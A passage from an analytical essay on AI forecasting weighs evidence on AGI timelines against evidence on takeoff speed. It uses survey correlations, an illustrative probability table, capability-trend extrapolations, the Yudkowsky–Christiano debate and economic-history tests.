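An earlier survey makes the second explanation more plausible. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) tested whether machine-learning researchers who expected human-level AI later also expected AI to reach narrower milestones later. It found no significant correlation, with p-values of about 0.7 and 0.8 in its two statistical models. If researchers based their timelines on these milestones, the two sets of dates should be correlated. If their dates for human-level AI don't depend on their dates for the milestones, the survey medians are a poor guide to how long takeoff will last.

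A correlation across forecasters also does not measure the conditional probabilities that the inference depends on. Suppose one forecaster gives 60% to near AGI and 80% to a fast takeoff, and another gives 10% and 30%. Short timelines and fast takeoff would correlate perfectly in a survey of the two, even if each forecaster considered the questions unrelated and would not change their view of takeoff on learning the date. Measuring what forecasters think the date implies requires asking them how likely a slow takeoff is *if* AGI arrives by 2030, and how likely it is if AGI arrives after 2045.

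### Which belief to revise

A forecaster whose timelines conflict with their view of takeoff should compare the evidence for each, leaving out anything that supports one only through the other. The next table starts from the same invented numbers, with near AGI at 15% and slow takeoff at 67.5%. Each factor shows how strongly some independent evidence favours near AGI over later AGI, or slow takeoff over fast.

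| Factor in favour of near AGI | Factor in favour of slow takeoff | Near AGI | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 35% | 54% |
| 1 | 3 | 8% | 86% |
| 3 | 3 | 20% | 78% |
| 10 | 3 | 45% | 61% |
| 3 | 10 | 11% | 92% |

In the third row, the two bodies of evidence are equally strong and both probabilities rise. Someone this uncertain doesn't have to give up either belief, because evidence for one only slightly lowers the probability of the other. When the evidence for one belief is much stronger, as in the last two rows, the probability of the other falls, even though there is good evidence for it too.

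Evidence about timelines increasingly comes from measurements of what AI can do. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, offers a forecast that is fairly easy to separate from takeoff. Its author presents it as a model of when AI will automate AI research, not of how quickly superintelligence will follow. One could accept the date and still expect superintelligence to take another six months or ten years. The forecast is harder to separate from takeoff on Christiano's test, which also depends on what happens in the years before 2032.

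The date these measurements imply depends on how the trend is extrapolated. Kokotajlo's forecasts rely heavily on how quickly AI is becoming able to do longer coding tasks. With his preferred curve, which gets steeper over time, the model's date for full automation of coding is 2029. With plain exponential growth and nothing else changed, the date is 2034, or 2030 if the faster pace of recent years continues. He called the trend the best single source of evidence and said he was nervous about relying on it so much.

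Independent evidence about takeoff comes mostly from history and analogy. Yudkowsky's best-known example is human evolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each multiplied the number of neurons by about four. The first step made little difference to the world, but the second led to nuclear weapons. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could suddenly make their descendants much better at it. He expects AI developers to find such improvements one at a time because they are trying to make their systems useful.

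Christiano's answer seems strong, but it removes only one reason to expect a jump. As further analogies, Christiano cites chess programs, ships and computers, which improved gradually, and Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons, the first aeroplane and Bitcoin. Kokotajlo complained that the debate, including his own part in it, relied too much on such comparisons and too little on models of how AI progress works.

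Economic history provides a more systematic test. AI Impacts used estimates of past world output to check whether the economy had always doubled in 4*n* years or less before it began to double in *n* years. It found two exceptions, both around the time of the agricultural revolution. Christiano had said his four-year threshold would break any plausible historical precedent, and he conceded that this was wrong. But he was sceptical of the numbers and suspected that later revisions would make the jumps less abrupt. The data for the earliest periods are population estimates combined with an assumption that output per person was roughly constant, so they can't support a strong conclusion either way.

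In late 2025, Kokotajlo still thought the evidence on timelines was better than the evidence on takeoff. He trusted the AI Futures Project's model less on takeoff than on timelines, and expected little new data about takeoff in the following year. He also thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than the value of any particular number. If he is right, forecasters should mostly adjust their view of takeoff to fit their timelines. Even then, someone with the numbers in the first table should consider a slow takeoff more likely than a fast one unless their chance of AGI within ten years is above about 41%.
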